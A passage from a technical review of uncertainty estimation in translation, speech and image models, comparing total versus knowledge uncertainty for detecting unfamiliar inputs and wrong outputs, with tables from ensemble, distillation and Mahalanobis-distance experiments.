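When the English–German system received French text, MI was usually higher than on English news but total uncertainty was usually lower. Data uncertainty must therefore have fallen, as expected if the system was copying its input.

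For shuffled English, total uncertainty scored 82.9% and MI scored 96.7%, which could result from either a rise or a fall in data uncertainty. If data and knowledge uncertainty vary equally across sentences, data uncertainty must have fallen by 0.7 standard deviations. If data uncertainty varies three times as much as knowledge uncertainty, it must have risen by about half of its own standard deviation.

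These are inferences from a simple model, not measurements. Real scores aren't normally distributed, and the two parts may be correlated. A strong correlation could also explain the near-tie in speech. If unclear audio makes each model less certain and makes the models disagree, all the measures will rank the recordings in a similar order. Depeweg and colleagues found a similar near-tie in one of their toy problems.

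### Disagreement on images mostly follows data uncertainty

In the image experiments that measured data uncertainty separately, it detected unfamiliar images about as well as total uncertainty did. This is direct evidence that data uncertainty rises on unfamiliar images. There is also evidence that disagreement adds little further information.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. For most of their analysis, they measured the uncertainty of a prediction as

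U(p) = 1 − Σ pₖ²

With this measure, the uncertainty of the average prediction equals the average uncertainty of the individual models plus the variance of their predictions. For example, if one model gives 90/10 and another gives 50/50, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. Their average prediction, 70/30, has an uncertainty of 0.42, and the variance is the remaining 0.08. The variance plays the same role here as MI does when entropy is the measure of uncertainty.

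The models disagreed more about unfamiliar images than familiar ones, as the usual theory predicts. But when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the individual models were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. The remaining differences were only a few percentage points or not statistically significant. The unfamiliar images were corrupted or came from new collections, but all belonged to familiar classes. Xia and Bouganis found similar results with images from new classes.

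The translation models, by contrast, probably disagree more about shuffled English sentences than about ordinary sentences for which they are individually just as uncertain. If their disagreement depended only on their individual uncertainty, MI could not detect shuffled sentences better than the best detector based on data uncertainty. Such a detector is unlikely to match MI's score, because total uncertainty scored far lower than MI. One possible reason for the extra disagreement is that each model interprets the jumbled words differently and assigns fairly high probability to its own translation.

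### Testing the explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why the tasks give different results. The table compares cases that differ in the features involved in these explanations. It shows the lead of knowledge uncertainty in ROC-AUC points, so a positive number means that knowledge uncertainty is the better detector. The measure of knowledge uncertainty is RMI in every row except CIFAR-100, which uses MI, and the sequence tasks use chain-rule estimates.

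| Unfamiliar input | Tokens or classes | Sequence? | Input | Lead of knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 40,000 | Yes | Text | +47.7 |
| Shuffled English | 40,000 | Yes | Text | +14.0 |
| Speech transcripts | 40,000 | Yes | Text | +6.6 |
| Noisier speech | 5,000 | Yes | Sound | +0.1 |
| Meetings | 5,000 | Yes | Sound | −1.7 |
| ImageNet-O | 1,000 | No | Image | +8.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | No | Image | −4.5 |
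| LSUN (CIFAR-100 models) | 100 | No | Image | +6.0 |

The number of classes can't be the main reason the results differ. Ryabinin and colleagues suggest that knowledge uncertainty may have a larger advantage in translation because there are 40,000 possible tokens, compared with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But the three text inputs in the table all went to the same English–German ensemble, so they share a vocabulary, and knowledge uncertainty's lead still ranges from 7 to 48 points. Its lead was also larger with 100 classes than in speech recognition with 5,000 tokens. Vocabulary size could still contribute to the gap on shuffled English, but no one has tested this by varying it while keeping the task the same.

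**Sequential output.** Ryabinin and colleagues also suggest that the cause may be the very large number of possible sequences, which could make entropy high whether or not the input is familiar. But speech recognition also produces sequences and has almost no gap, and there is a gap on ImageNet-O, where the output is not a sequence. The suggestion also doesn't explain the largest gaps, because total uncertainty would score about 50% if entropy were always high, and it scored well below that on French and German text.

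Translation models receive discrete tokens, while speech and image models receive continuous signals. Malinin and Gales argue that tokens contain less information about where the input came from. This might explain why foreign speech is easier to detect than foreign text, but it doesn't explain why two measures computed from the same predictions differ so much. Knowledge uncertainty detects shuffled English almost perfectly, so the tokens must contain enough information to detect it. The two measures also differ on ImageNet-O and CIFAR-100, where the input is continuous.

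The type of input may still matter indirectly, because a model can copy only if its input and output are both text.

Copying is the best explanation for the reversed rankings on foreign text. When Malinin and Gales supplied copied outputs, total uncertainty failed in the same way as it did on the system's own translations. Copying would also explain why BLEU variance did worse than guessing on French text but scored 99.5% on French speech, where the models can't all produce the same copy.

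The ImageNet-O result probably has a similar cause, since its images also tend to make classifiers confident. In both cases, this confidence keeps data uncertainty from rising, and total uncertainty relies on that rise to detect the shift. But this doesn't explain the result for shuffled English. Malinin and Gales report copying only for foreign text, and total uncertainty was usually higher for shuffled sentences than for ordinary ones.

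An ordinary sentence can have many good translations, so data uncertainty in translation is high and can vary widely between sentences. Malinin and Gales argue that knowledge uncertainty is valuable in translation because it excludes this variation. This argument fits both the gap on shuffled English and the near-tie in speech recognition, where data uncertainty is low.

On its own, this explanation can't account for scores below 50%. In the invented example, more variation in data uncertainty moves total uncertainty's score towards 50%, but not past it unless data uncertainty also falls. The explanation also predicts a clear gap between total uncertainty and RMI for the speech transcripts, since their translations are scored against the same English news. With joint-sequence estimates, however, total uncertainty was less than a point behind RMI. Data uncertainty may have risen on the transcripts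 and offset the noise, but Malinin and Gales don't report it.

Experiments on small images only partly support Malinin and colleagues' expectation that the split would be more useful on tasks with more data uncertainty. Their ensembles had an average negative log-probability of 0.19 nats per image on CIFAR-10, 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 1.51 on Tiny ImageNet, although these figures are an imperfect guide to data uncertainty because they include the models' mistakes. As expected, MI had an advantage on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, however, which had the highest average, MI was ahead on only one of the two OOD sets. In Fathullah and Gales's later CIFAR-100 experiment, total uncertainty did better, so the dataset alone doesn't determine the result.

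The most plausible account of the translation results combines the last two explanations. Variation between ordinary sentences makes total uncertainty a weaker detector of shift, and copying then makes foreign text rank as less uncertain than ordinary text. Copying may also do more harm in translation because ordinary translation is so uncertain. A copied token has almost no entropy, which is far below the typical level for translation but would not be far below the level for clean speech.

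### Experiments that could separate them

The easiest test would be to report data uncertainty separately for translation and speech, because Malinin and Gales's method already computes every probability needed. This would show whether data uncertainty falls on foreign text and rises on noisy speech. Researchers could also repeat the comparison by Abe and colleagues and check whether models disagree more about shuffled sentences than about ordinary ones with the same data uncertainty.

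To isolate the effect of copying, researchers could train two translation ensembles, one on the usual data and one on the same data without copied sentence pairs. If copying causes the reversal, total uncertainty should score much higher on foreign text in the second ensemble, provided that filtering stops the copying. Any remaining gap would need another explanation. Training with vocabularies of 5,000 and 40,000 tokens would similarly test the effect of vocabulary size.

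The most informative experiment would test models that translate English recordings directly into German text. This task has many valid outputs, but its input is continuous and the models can't copy it. Researchers could play the words of each recording in random order to imitate shuffled English. If knowledge uncertainty still had a large lead in detecting the shift, the gap would not require discrete input or copying, and the many valid translations would be the more likely cause. If the lead disappeared, that would count against this explanation.

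These experiments should also use more natural shifts than shuffled or foreign text. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) tests OOD detection in translation on three datasets: medical summaries (Khresmoi), noisy online comments (MTNT) and articles about Kyoto (KFTT). Models are less likely to copy such text when it is in the source language, so if knowledge uncertainty consistently performed best on all three, it would be hard to attribute that to copying.

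## Which uncertainty is better at finding wrong outputs?

Total uncertainty is usually better than knowledge uncertainty at finding wrong outputs. In Malinin and Gales's experiments, it led by three to five points in speech recognition and by about seven and seventeen points on two translation tasks. Their translation scoring probably exaggerates its lead on those two tasks. Knowledge uncertainty can do better when a task has many acceptable outputs and none of them counts as an error.

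Finding wrong outputs is a different task from finding unfamiliar inputs. If a translation system trained on news translates a recipe correctly but gets an ambiguous headline wrong, an OOD detector should flag the recipe and an error detector should flag the headline.

### The prediction rejection ratio

Suppose a human expert can correct only some of a system's outputs. A good uncertainty score would rank the worst outputs as the most uncertain, so that the expert could correct them first. To test this, Malinin and Gales sort the outputs from most to least uncertain and replace them one at a time with the human reference. After each replacement, they recalculate the average error over the whole test set.

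For example, suppose two of four transcripts are wrong, and an uncertainty score ranks the four in the order wrong, right, wrong, right. The table shows the percentage of wrong transcripts left after each correction.

| Order of correction | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| By uncertainty | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, on average | 50 | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 0 |

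The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) compares the improvement over random order with the best possible improvement:

PRR = (area between the random and uncertainty curves) / (area between the random and perfect curves)

Here the perfect order beats random order by 12.5, 25 and 12.5 points at the three middle steps, a total of 50. The order given by the uncertainty score beats random order by 12.5, 0 and 12.5 points, a total of 25, so the PRR is 25/50, or 50%. A perfect order has a PRR of 100%, and a random one averages 0%. A negative PRR means the score tends to be higher for good outputs than for bad ones.

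PRR does not depend on how often the system is wrong, so it can compare systems with different error rates. Some later papers drop the rejected outputs, instead of correcting them, and measure the quality of the rest. This suits a system that can decline to answer.

### Results for whole outputs

Malinin and Gales measured error with sentence-level BLEU for translation and word error rate for speech. These are the PRR percentages for their ensembles:

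| Test set | Entropy, chain-rule | Entropy, joint-sequence | MI, chain-rule | RMI, chain-rule | RMI, joint-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 28.1 | 45.8 | 27.3 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| English–French news | 25.9 | 39.0 | 29.8 | 28.8 | 32.4 |
| Clean speech | 61.2 | 65.9 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 61.0 |
| Noisier speech | 68.8 | 71.7 | 67.4 | 63.2 | 64.8 |
| Meetings | 57.2 | 66.8 | 54.2 | 50.6 | 63.5 |

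Joint-sequence entropy, the estimate of total uncertainty that uses only the chosen tokens' probabilities, is best on all five test sets.

In translation, total uncertainty finds wrong outputs better than knowledge uncertainty only with the joint-sequence estimate. Chain-rule entropy, another estimate of total uncertainty, does about as well as the knowledge measures on English–German and worse than all of them on English–French. The advantage therefore requires both total uncertainty and the probability of the chosen output.

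The gap also narrows on unfamiliar text. In a second set of results, which used translations produced by whole-sequence averaging, joint-sequence entropy beat joint-sequence RMI by 16.2 points on English–German news but by only 6.6 on medical summaries. For English–French, the lead fell from 6.4 points to 0.2. A likely reason is that the models' lack of knowledge causes a larger share of the mistakes on medical text.

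### Why data uncertainty helps

A model can be wrong because it has not learned enough or because the input does not determine the answer. An unclear recording causes transcription errors even if every model in the ensemble has learned all it can about such recordings. Knowledge uncertainty leaves out this second source of error.

If the ensemble's probabilities are well calibrated, tokens with a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. The chance that the chosen token is wrong is then one minus its probability under the predictive posterior, whatever the source of the uncertainty. If two models both give 60/40, the more likely token has a 40% chance of being wrong, but MI is zero. If one model gives 99/1 and the other gives 80/20, the chance of an error is only 10.5%, but MI is 0.06 nats. Total uncertainty is 0.67 nats in the first case and 0.34 nats in the second, so it correctly ranks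 the first as more likely to be wrong, whereas MI reverses the order.

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) describes two rules for deciding when a system should decline to answer. The Bayesian rule uses total uncertainty, and the epistemic rule uses only knowledge uncertainty. In a regression example, total uncertainty is the noise in the data plus the uncertainty about the model's parameters. The epistemic rule ignores the noise, so it would accept an input whose answer is mostly random, provided the model had learned how noisy that answer is.

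### Why the chosen output matters

Entropy depends on the probabilities of all possible tokens at a position, so it can be high even when the chosen token is probably right. Suppose the ensemble splits its probability evenly between two tokens at one position, and at another gives one token 70% and thirty others 1% each. Entropy is higher at the second position (1.63 nats, against 0.69 at the first). But by these probabilities, the chosen token is more likely to be wrong at the first position (50%) than at the second (30%). The negative log-probability of the chosen token ranks the positions correctly, with 0.69 nats at the first and 0.36 at the second.

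Malinin and Gales explain the joint-sequence estimate's better performance this way, and their results fit the explanation. In translation, where the models spread their probability over many alternatives, switching from chain-rule to joint-sequence entropy raises the PRR by 13 to 18 points. The gain is 3 to 5 points on recorded books, where the models are confident, and about 10 points on meetings, where they are less confident.

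For the same reason, the other outputs in the beam don't help with error detection. The scores above use only the best output. Including the rest had little effect or made error detection worse, and giving them more weight with a higher temperature made it much worse. In translation, both changes had improved OOD detection, which benefits from more information about the input.

Dividing by length is essential here because word error rate is an average per word. On meetings, skipping this step cut the PRR of joint-sequence entropy from 66.8% to 26.6% and left MI slightly worse than random, at −1.2%.

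### Finding individual wrong words

Malinin and Gales also tried to find the wrong tokens within each transcript. They aligned the transcripts with the references and marked every inserted or substituted token as an error. They did not try this for translation, where a correct token can look like an error if the reference uses a different word or word order.

The metric is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong tokens that the detector flags. Random flagging scores the same as the token error rate, so each row below has its own baseline. All values are percentages.

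| Test set | Token error rate | Chosen token's negative log-probability | Entropy | MI | RMI for the chosen token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 3.8 | 36.3 | 34.7 | 32.7 | 33.4 |
| Noisier speech | 10.2 | 43.3 | 42.4 | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| Meetings | 41.2 | 74.6 | 71.7 | 71.8 | 72.3 |

The chosen token's probability works best again, but the differences are small. Every measure is far better than random flagging, and entropy and MI perform equally well on meetings. Restricting RMI to the chosen token also makes it a better detector than MI.

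### The limits of BLEU

BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, so it can give a good translation a low score. If the reference is "Kommst du?" and the system writes "Kommen Sie?", the two share only the question mark. Low uncertainty on such an output lowers the uncertainty score's PRR, even though the translation is good.

BLEU also limits how much an operator can gain by correcting the worst translations first. On the two test sets of recorded books, 55% to 75% of the transcripts have a word error rate of 10% or less, so correcting a few very bad ones removes much of the total error. Sentence-level BLEU scores are spread more evenly, and few translations reach 100. Correcting translations in a perfectly ranked order therefore raises the average score only a little faster than correcting them in random order.

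A sentence with many valid translations has high data uncertainty, and a correct translation of it is less likely to match the reference. Total uncertainty can therefore predict a low BLEU score even when nothing is wrong with the translation, which may account for part of its seventeen-point lead on English–German. Speech recognition doesn't have this problem, so total uncertainty's smaller lead there is better evidence. Malinin and Gales suggest human ratings as a better but more expensive test for translation.

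### When several outputs are right

Data uncertainty may be misleading if a test accepts any valid output. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) counts an object mentioned in an image caption as hallucinated if the image does not contain it. Many different captions can accurately describe the same image, so uncertainty between two accurate words does not indicate a hallucination.

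Xiao and Wang used ensembles to measure how strongly data and knowledge uncertainty each correlated with hallucination in four kinds of captioning model. Knowledge uncertainty had the higher correlation in all four. The difference was small for the simplest model (0.313 against 0.299 for data uncertainty) and largest for the Transformer (0.269 against 0.131). They also report that knowledge uncertainty was more indicative of hallucination than total uncertainty. All of these correlations are weak, so none of the measures would be a reliable detector by itself.

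In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 questions with one right answer and matched each with a version that had several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five language models, and all 16 had a lower average PRR on the questions with several right answers. The score based on the answer's probability fell from 58.0% to 41.7%, and average token entropy fell from 59.3% to 40.5%. These two scores are almost equal on both sets, so the large advantage that scoring the chosen output has in translation does not extend to this task. The experiment did not include a measure of ensemble disagreement, so it doesn't show whether the PRR of knowledge uncertainty would have fallen less.

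### Confident errors

Some wrong outputs have low data uncertainty because the model is confident in its mistake. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) looked for these outputs by comparing the answers of five language models from different developers. They defined data uncertainty as the average difference in meaning between one model's answers, and total uncertainty as the average difference in meaning between that model's answers and those of the whole group. Knowledge uncertainty is total uncertainty minus data uncertainty.

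Across ten tasks, including German–English translation, total uncertainty was better than data uncertainty at deciding which answers to withhold. Both used ten sampled answers per question, so the improvement didn't come from extra samples. Knowledge uncertainty separated right from wrong answers less well as data uncertainty rose. This supports using data and knowledge uncertainty together, since each finds errors that the other misses.

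### Errors in automatic quality scores

The same question arises for programs that grade translations, though here the uncertainty is about the grade rather than the translation. COMET is a neural network that predicts the score a human would give, based on the source sentence, the translation and a reference. *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues, 2021) used dropout and ensembles to add confidence intervals to COMET's scores. *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zerva, Glushkova and colleagues, 2022) then tried to separate the sources of uncertainty.

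To estimate data uncertainty, they trained the network to predict a variance σ² along with its score μ. For a human score q, the training loss is

(q − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

A larger predicted variance reduces the penalty for a wrong score but increases the second term of the loss, so the network learns to predict a high variance only where its errors are likely to be large. Adding this predicted variance to the variance of the network's scores across dropout runs gives total uncertainty. Zerva and colleagues also train a second network to predict the size of the first one's errors, mainly to capture knowledge uncertainty. The table gives the correlation between each estimate and the actual error on two sets of human ratings.

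| Estimate | 2020 ratings | 2021 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance across dropout runs | 0.106 | 0.179 |
| Variance across five models | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Predicted variance (data) | 0.177 | 0.307 |
| Predicted variance plus dropout (total) | 0.254 | 0.311 |
| Second network | 0.182 | 0.285 |

Total uncertainty predicts errors best on both sets, though on the 2021 ratings it barely beats data uncertainty. The other estimates are useful for narrower purposes. When the researchers gave COMET a good and a bad reference for the same translation, the estimates that included predicted variance were much better at identifying the good one. When they moved from news to transcribed talks, the second network's average uncertainty rose, while predicted variance stayed about the same. Disagreement between models or dropout runs fell, although a score used to detect OOD inputs should rise on them.

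### Choosing a measure

An operator should choose which translations or transcripts a person checks by ranking them by the negative log-probability of the output under the ensemble, divided by its length. Joint-sequence RMI over the whole beam is better for finding text that a translation system was not trained for. One beam search provides both scores, so a translation service can set a separate threshold for each. Separate thresholds matter for copied text, which would pass the error check because of its high probability but might still be caught by RMI.

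For speech recognition, joint-sequence entropy works well for both finding wrong outputs and detecting distribution shift. In tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as captioning, data uncertainty may reflect only a choice between good answers. For these tasks, the operator should test total and knowledge uncertainty on outputs that people have already marked as right or wrong.

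## Can one model provide the split without running an ensemble?

A single model can separate data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty if it is trained to reproduce both the average and the spread of an ensemble's predictions. In translation, such a model detects shuffled English almost exactly as well as the ensemble, but it is clearly worse at detecting text in the wrong language. Some detectors instead measure how far an input lies from the training data, without separating the two uncertainties. They need only one model and often outperform ensembles.

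### What ordinary distillation loses

An ensemble takes much more compute than a single model for every prediction. When Vazhentsev and colleagues timed their detectors on shuffled English, a single translation model took 834 seconds and a five-model ensemble took 9,533. Computing Xiao and colleagues' BLEU variance, which needs repeated runs with dropout, took 4,110 seconds in the same test.

Distillation trains one model (the student) to imitate another model or an ensemble (the teacher). In the ordinary version, the student minimises the KL divergence from the ensemble's average prediction to its own. The student keeps part of the ensemble's gain in quality. In the English–German experiments of Ryabinin and colleagues, a single model scored 28.8 BLEU, an ordinary student 29.4 and the ensemble 30.1.

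But the student is trained only on the average of the members' predictions, which can be the same whether those predictions agree or disagree. The student's entropy approximates the ensemble's total uncertainty, but we can't tell from it how much of that uncertainty came from disagreement.

One remedy is to give the student a separate output for each ensemble member, which *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) calls one-to-one distillation. Ryabinin and colleagues decided against it because ten sets of outputs over 1,000 or more classes add noticeable computation. Imitating ten members well also requires the network to branch early, which adds more computation.

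### A distribution over predictions

Malinin and colleagues proposed distribution distillation in 2019. Their student produces a positive number αₖ for each of the K classes or tokens, by taking the exponential of its logits. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, in which every random draw is itself a set of K probabilities. A draw plays the part of one ensemble member's prediction. If α₀ is the sum of the αₖ, the average prediction is

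p̄ₖ = αₖ / α₀

An ordinary network uses the same calculation to turn logits into probabilities. Multiplying every αₖ by 10 leaves the average unchanged, so an ordinary network doesn't use the sum α₀. In a Dirichlet student, α₀ represents how much the ensemble's members agree. The higher it is, the closer the draws are to the average.

The measures of uncertainty then follow by formula, without any sampling:

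total uncertainty = −Σ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ

data uncertainty = ψ(α₀ + 1) − Σ p̄ₖ ψ(αₖ + 1)

MI = total uncertainty − data uncertainty

EPKL = (K − 1) / α₀

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and RMI is EPKL minus MI. The table shows three Dirichlet distributions over "Kommst" and "Kommen", with uncertainties in nats. Each distribution gives both words an average probability of 50%.

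| α for each token | Total | Data | MI | RMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

At α = 100, nearly every draw is close to 50/50, as if all the ensemble members had learned that the English is ambiguous. At α = 0.1, most draws give nearly all the probability to one token, but which token that is varies from draw to draw.

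A student model for translation produces one Dirichlet distribution at each position, and the system sums the token-level values along the output. The exact MI of a sequence depends on which ensemble member made each earlier prediction, but the student's output doesn't include that information. RMI doesn't require it if the system averages the members' predictions token by token, so RMI suits this kind of student better.

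### Why the original loss fails with many classes

Malinin and colleagues trained the student by minimising the negative log-likelihood of each ensemble member's prediction. This worked on small images with up to 200 classes, helped by a schedule that softened the predictions early in training. Ryabinin and colleagues could not get training to begin converging on ImageNet or translation.

They traced the problem to the loss gradient, which determines how much each training step changes each logit. With pₘₖ for the probability that member m gives to token k, the gradient for logit k is

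αₖ × [ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀) − (1/M) Σₘ ln pₘₖ]

The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so improbable tokens produce large gradients. Suppose the vocabulary has 40,000 tokens, the student starts with every αₖ at 1, and the ensemble gives one token 99.99% and divides the rest evenly. The gradient's magnitude is then 11.2 for the likely token and 8.6 for each of the other 39,999, so the improbable tokens together have about 31,000 times the gradient of the likely one. With the ordinary distillation loss, their combined gradient would equal that of the likely token. Training therefore mostly adjusts exactly how improbable each unlikely token is, which has almost no effect on the translation.

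A large vocabulary makes this problem worse, but the problem can occur without one. In *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, Fathullah, Xia and Gales tried the original loss on an artificial problem with only three classes, and training diverged. The large gradients came from regions where the ensemble was very confident.

### The proxy target

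Ryabinin and colleagues changed both the target and the loss. They replaced the members' separate predictions with a single Dirichlet distribution, the proxy, whose parameters βₖ are

β̃₀ = (K − 1) / (2 Σₖ p̄ₖ [ln p̄ₖ − (1/M) Σₘ ln pₘₖ])

βₖ = p̄ₖ β̃₀ + 1

The sum in the first formula is the ensemble's RMI for that token, so β̃₀ is (K − 1) divided by twice the RMI. A Dirichlet distribution has an EPKL of (K − 1)/α₀, and RMI is about half of EPKL when disagreement is mild, so the proxy has roughly the same RMI as the ensemble. For the pair of models that give 90/10 and 50/50, RMI is 0.12 nats and β̃₀ is 4.2, so the two parameters are 4.0 and 2.3.

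Adding 1 to each parameter keeps the digamma function out of the range where it changes very steeply. Ryabinin and colleagues found this important for stable training and did the same to the student's parameters. They did not try to preserve finer structure, such as an ensemble whose members split into two groups.

The new loss is the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ proxy). Apart from a constant, it equals

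β̃₀ × E[−Σ p̄ₖ ln πₖ] + KL(student ‖ uniform Dirichlet)

where p̄ₖ is the ensemble's average probability for token k, as in the formulas for the proxy, and π is a draw from the student's distribution. The first term weights each token by its average probability, so improbable tokens matter little. The second keeps the student's distribution from becoming too narrow. The usual order, KL(proxy ‖ student), has the same gradient problem as the original loss, and training with it also failed.

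### How well the student detects unfamiliar inputs

Ryabinin and colleagues distilled their ten English–German models five times with different random seeds. These are the average ROC-AUC percentages for the students:

| OOD input | Ordinary student, entropy | Dirichlet student, total uncertainty | Dirichlet student, RMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled English | 79.5 | 78.3 | 97.1 |
| Speech transcripts | 75.9 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
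| German | 35.4 | 38.3 | 70.9 |
| French | 15.6 | 15.9 | 60.1 |

The ROC-AUC of the student's RMI is nearly equal to the ensemble's on shuffled English and five points higher on transcripts, but 12 points lower on German and 14 lower on French. Knowledge uncertainty still detects shift better than total uncertainty in a single model, and its advantage is still largest where total uncertainty tends to rank shifted inputs below in-domain ones. On French, though, the student's ROC-AUC is 60%, so it misranks two in five pairs of shifted and in-domain inputs.

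Distillation lowered translation quality only slightly, to a BLEU score of 29.5, but it did not help detect wrong translations. The student's total uncertainty and RMI both had a PRR of about 36%, the same as the entropy of a single undistilled model.

The method was least successful on ImageNet-O. The image student scored 52.0% with total uncertainty and 53.2% with RMI, while the ensemble scored 62.7% with RMI, so the student lost nearly all of the ensemble's signal. RMI computed directly from the proxy scored 62.9%, so the loss must have come in training the student to reproduce the proxy.

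A likely reason is that the student trains only on familiar inputs, such as ordinary photographs or English news. It learns how much the ensemble disagrees about these and has to extrapolate to anything else. The ensemble's ten models can extrapolate differently from one another, but the student makes a single extrapolation, which may happen to predict agreement. This would also explain the weaker results on foreign text. On the other three image sets, the student's total uncertainty beat its RMI by two to three points, much as the ensemble's did.

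Using a student does not reduce the resources needed for training, because the ten models must be trained first and must all fit in memory during distillation. According to its abstract, the conference version of the paper also applies the method to speech recognition with 5,000 tokens.

### Modelling the logits instead

Fathullah, Xia and Gales dropped the Dirichlet distribution. For every token in the vocabulary, their student predicts a centre μ and a scale σ for the ensemble's logits. These define a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails:

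density of logit z = exp(−|z − μ| / σ) / (2σ)

The training loss averages |z − μ|/σ + ln σ over the members' logits z. Its gradient with respect to μ has magnitude 1/σ however far z is from μ, so a very improbable token can't dominate training just because its logit is extreme. Two members can have different logits but identical probabilities, so the researchers first shift each member's logits to a common scale. They also add the ordinary distillation loss for stability.

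The system uses only the centres to translate. To measure uncertainty, it draws several sets of logits from a single run of the network, converts each set to probabilities and treats these as the predictions of an ensemble. The English–German student has 78 million parameters, compared with 61 million for an ordinary model and 305 million for a five-model ensemble.

The teacher was a snapshot ensemble of five versions of one model, saved during a single training run as the learning rate rose and fell. Training both the teacher and the student took about twice as long as training one model, while training five separate models took five times as long.

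The researchers tested the method on an English–German system and a larger English–Russian one, using three kinds of unfamiliar English: medical summaries, Reddit comments and articles about Kyoto. The Dirichlet student in this table uses the proxy target. All values are ROC-AUC percentages.

| OOD input | Five separate models, total | Five separate models, MI | Dirichlet student, MI | Laplace student, total | Laplace student, MI |
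|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, En–De | 48.0 | 61.9 | 57.1 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Reddit, En–De | 64.5 | 63.7 | 65.6 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| Kyoto, En–De | 30.1 | 44.0 | 36.2 | 37.8 | 48.8 |
| Medical, En–Ru | 39.3 | 53.2 | 52.9 | 51.0 | 63.4 |
| Reddit, En–Ru | 70.8 | 69.0 | 69.4 | 72.6 | 70.2 |
| Kyoto, En–Ru | 51.0 | 60.3 | 60.0 | 63.2 | 70.2 |

The Laplace student beats the ensemble on all six, with either measure. Its translations are about as good, with BLEU scores of 27.1 against 26.7 for German and 26.7 against 26.8 for Russian. But the detection scores are modest, and on the Kyoto articles the English–German student is still slightly worse than guessing.

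In translation, MI, the measure of knowledge uncertainty, detects the medical and Kyoto texts much better than total uncertainty does. These texts are in English, so MI's advantage isn't limited to foreign text that a model copies. On Reddit comments the two perform similarly, and total uncertainty is slightly ahead in the Russian system.

Sentence length explains some of the pattern. The ensemble became more confident as its output got longer, even when uncertainty was averaged over tokens. The medical and Kyoto sentences are longer than the news sentences (31 and 35 tokens, compared with 28), so this bias makes them look familiar. The Laplace student's total uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with length.

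To find out why a student could detect unfamiliar text better than its teacher, Fathullah, Xia and Gales fitted a Laplace distribution directly to the logits of the five separate English–German models and drew samples from it, without a student. The detection score using MI rose from 61.9% to 72.1% on medical text and from 44.0% to 55.4% on the Kyoto articles, but fell from 63.7% to 56.1% on Reddit. Most of the gain on medical text therefore comes from the Laplace distribution and not from distillation, though the researchers don't know why the distribution helps.

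This makes the student's MI harder to interpret. The Laplace distribution varies each token's logit independently, and the researchers note that it often overestimates the spread. Some of the disagreement in its samples never occurred between members of the ensemble. This may not hurt detection, but it means the student represents the ensemble's disagreement less accurately. The experiments also left out shuffled and foreign text, so they don't show whether the Laplace student avoids the Dirichlet student's losses on such text.

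### Measuring distance from the training data

A cheaper approach skips disagreement and looks at a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes internally for each token. Vazhentsev and colleagues averaged these over all the tokens of the input to get one vector h per sentence. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution to the vectors of the training sentences, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and scored a new sentence by its Mahalanobis distance:

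MD = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This is a squared distance that accounts for how much the training data vary in each direction. A sentence 6 units from the mean along one direction scores 9 if the standard deviation in that direction is 2, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 6.

They tested this on five copies of mBART, a multilingual pretrained model, further trained for each language pair. These are the ROC-AUC percentages. The single-model score is based on the probability the model assigns to its outputs, and the distance uses one model's encoder, the part that reads the input.

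| OOD input | One model, probability | Ensemble, total uncertainty | Ensemble, MI | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled English, En–De | 58 | 58 | 77 | 100 |
| French, En–De | 37 | 36 | 58 | 92 |
| Speech transcripts, En–De | 80 | 80 | 97 | 100 |
| Reddit, En–De | 67 | 65 | 66 | 75 |
| Shuffled English, En–Ru | 88 | 88 | 82 | 95 |
| French, En–Ru | 87 | 88 | 65 | 74 |
| Speech transcripts, En–Ru | 97 | 97 | 95 | 86 |
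| Reddit, En–Ru | 79 | 78 | 70 | 72 |

The distance is the best detector on all four English–German shifts, most strikingly on French, where copying makes total uncertainty a poor detector. The distance took 152 seconds to compute. In a question-answering test, a system for English questions received Russian ones and confidently produced nonsense. The distance scored 100% on this test, compared with 7% for MI.

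The distance does less well on English–Russian, where a single model's output probability beats it on three of the four shifts. Density methods fall 13 points short on French, though Vazhentsev and colleagues call the shortfall on French and Reddit slight. The near-perfect scores on transcripts may be partly due to formatting, since the printed examples are entirely in capitals.

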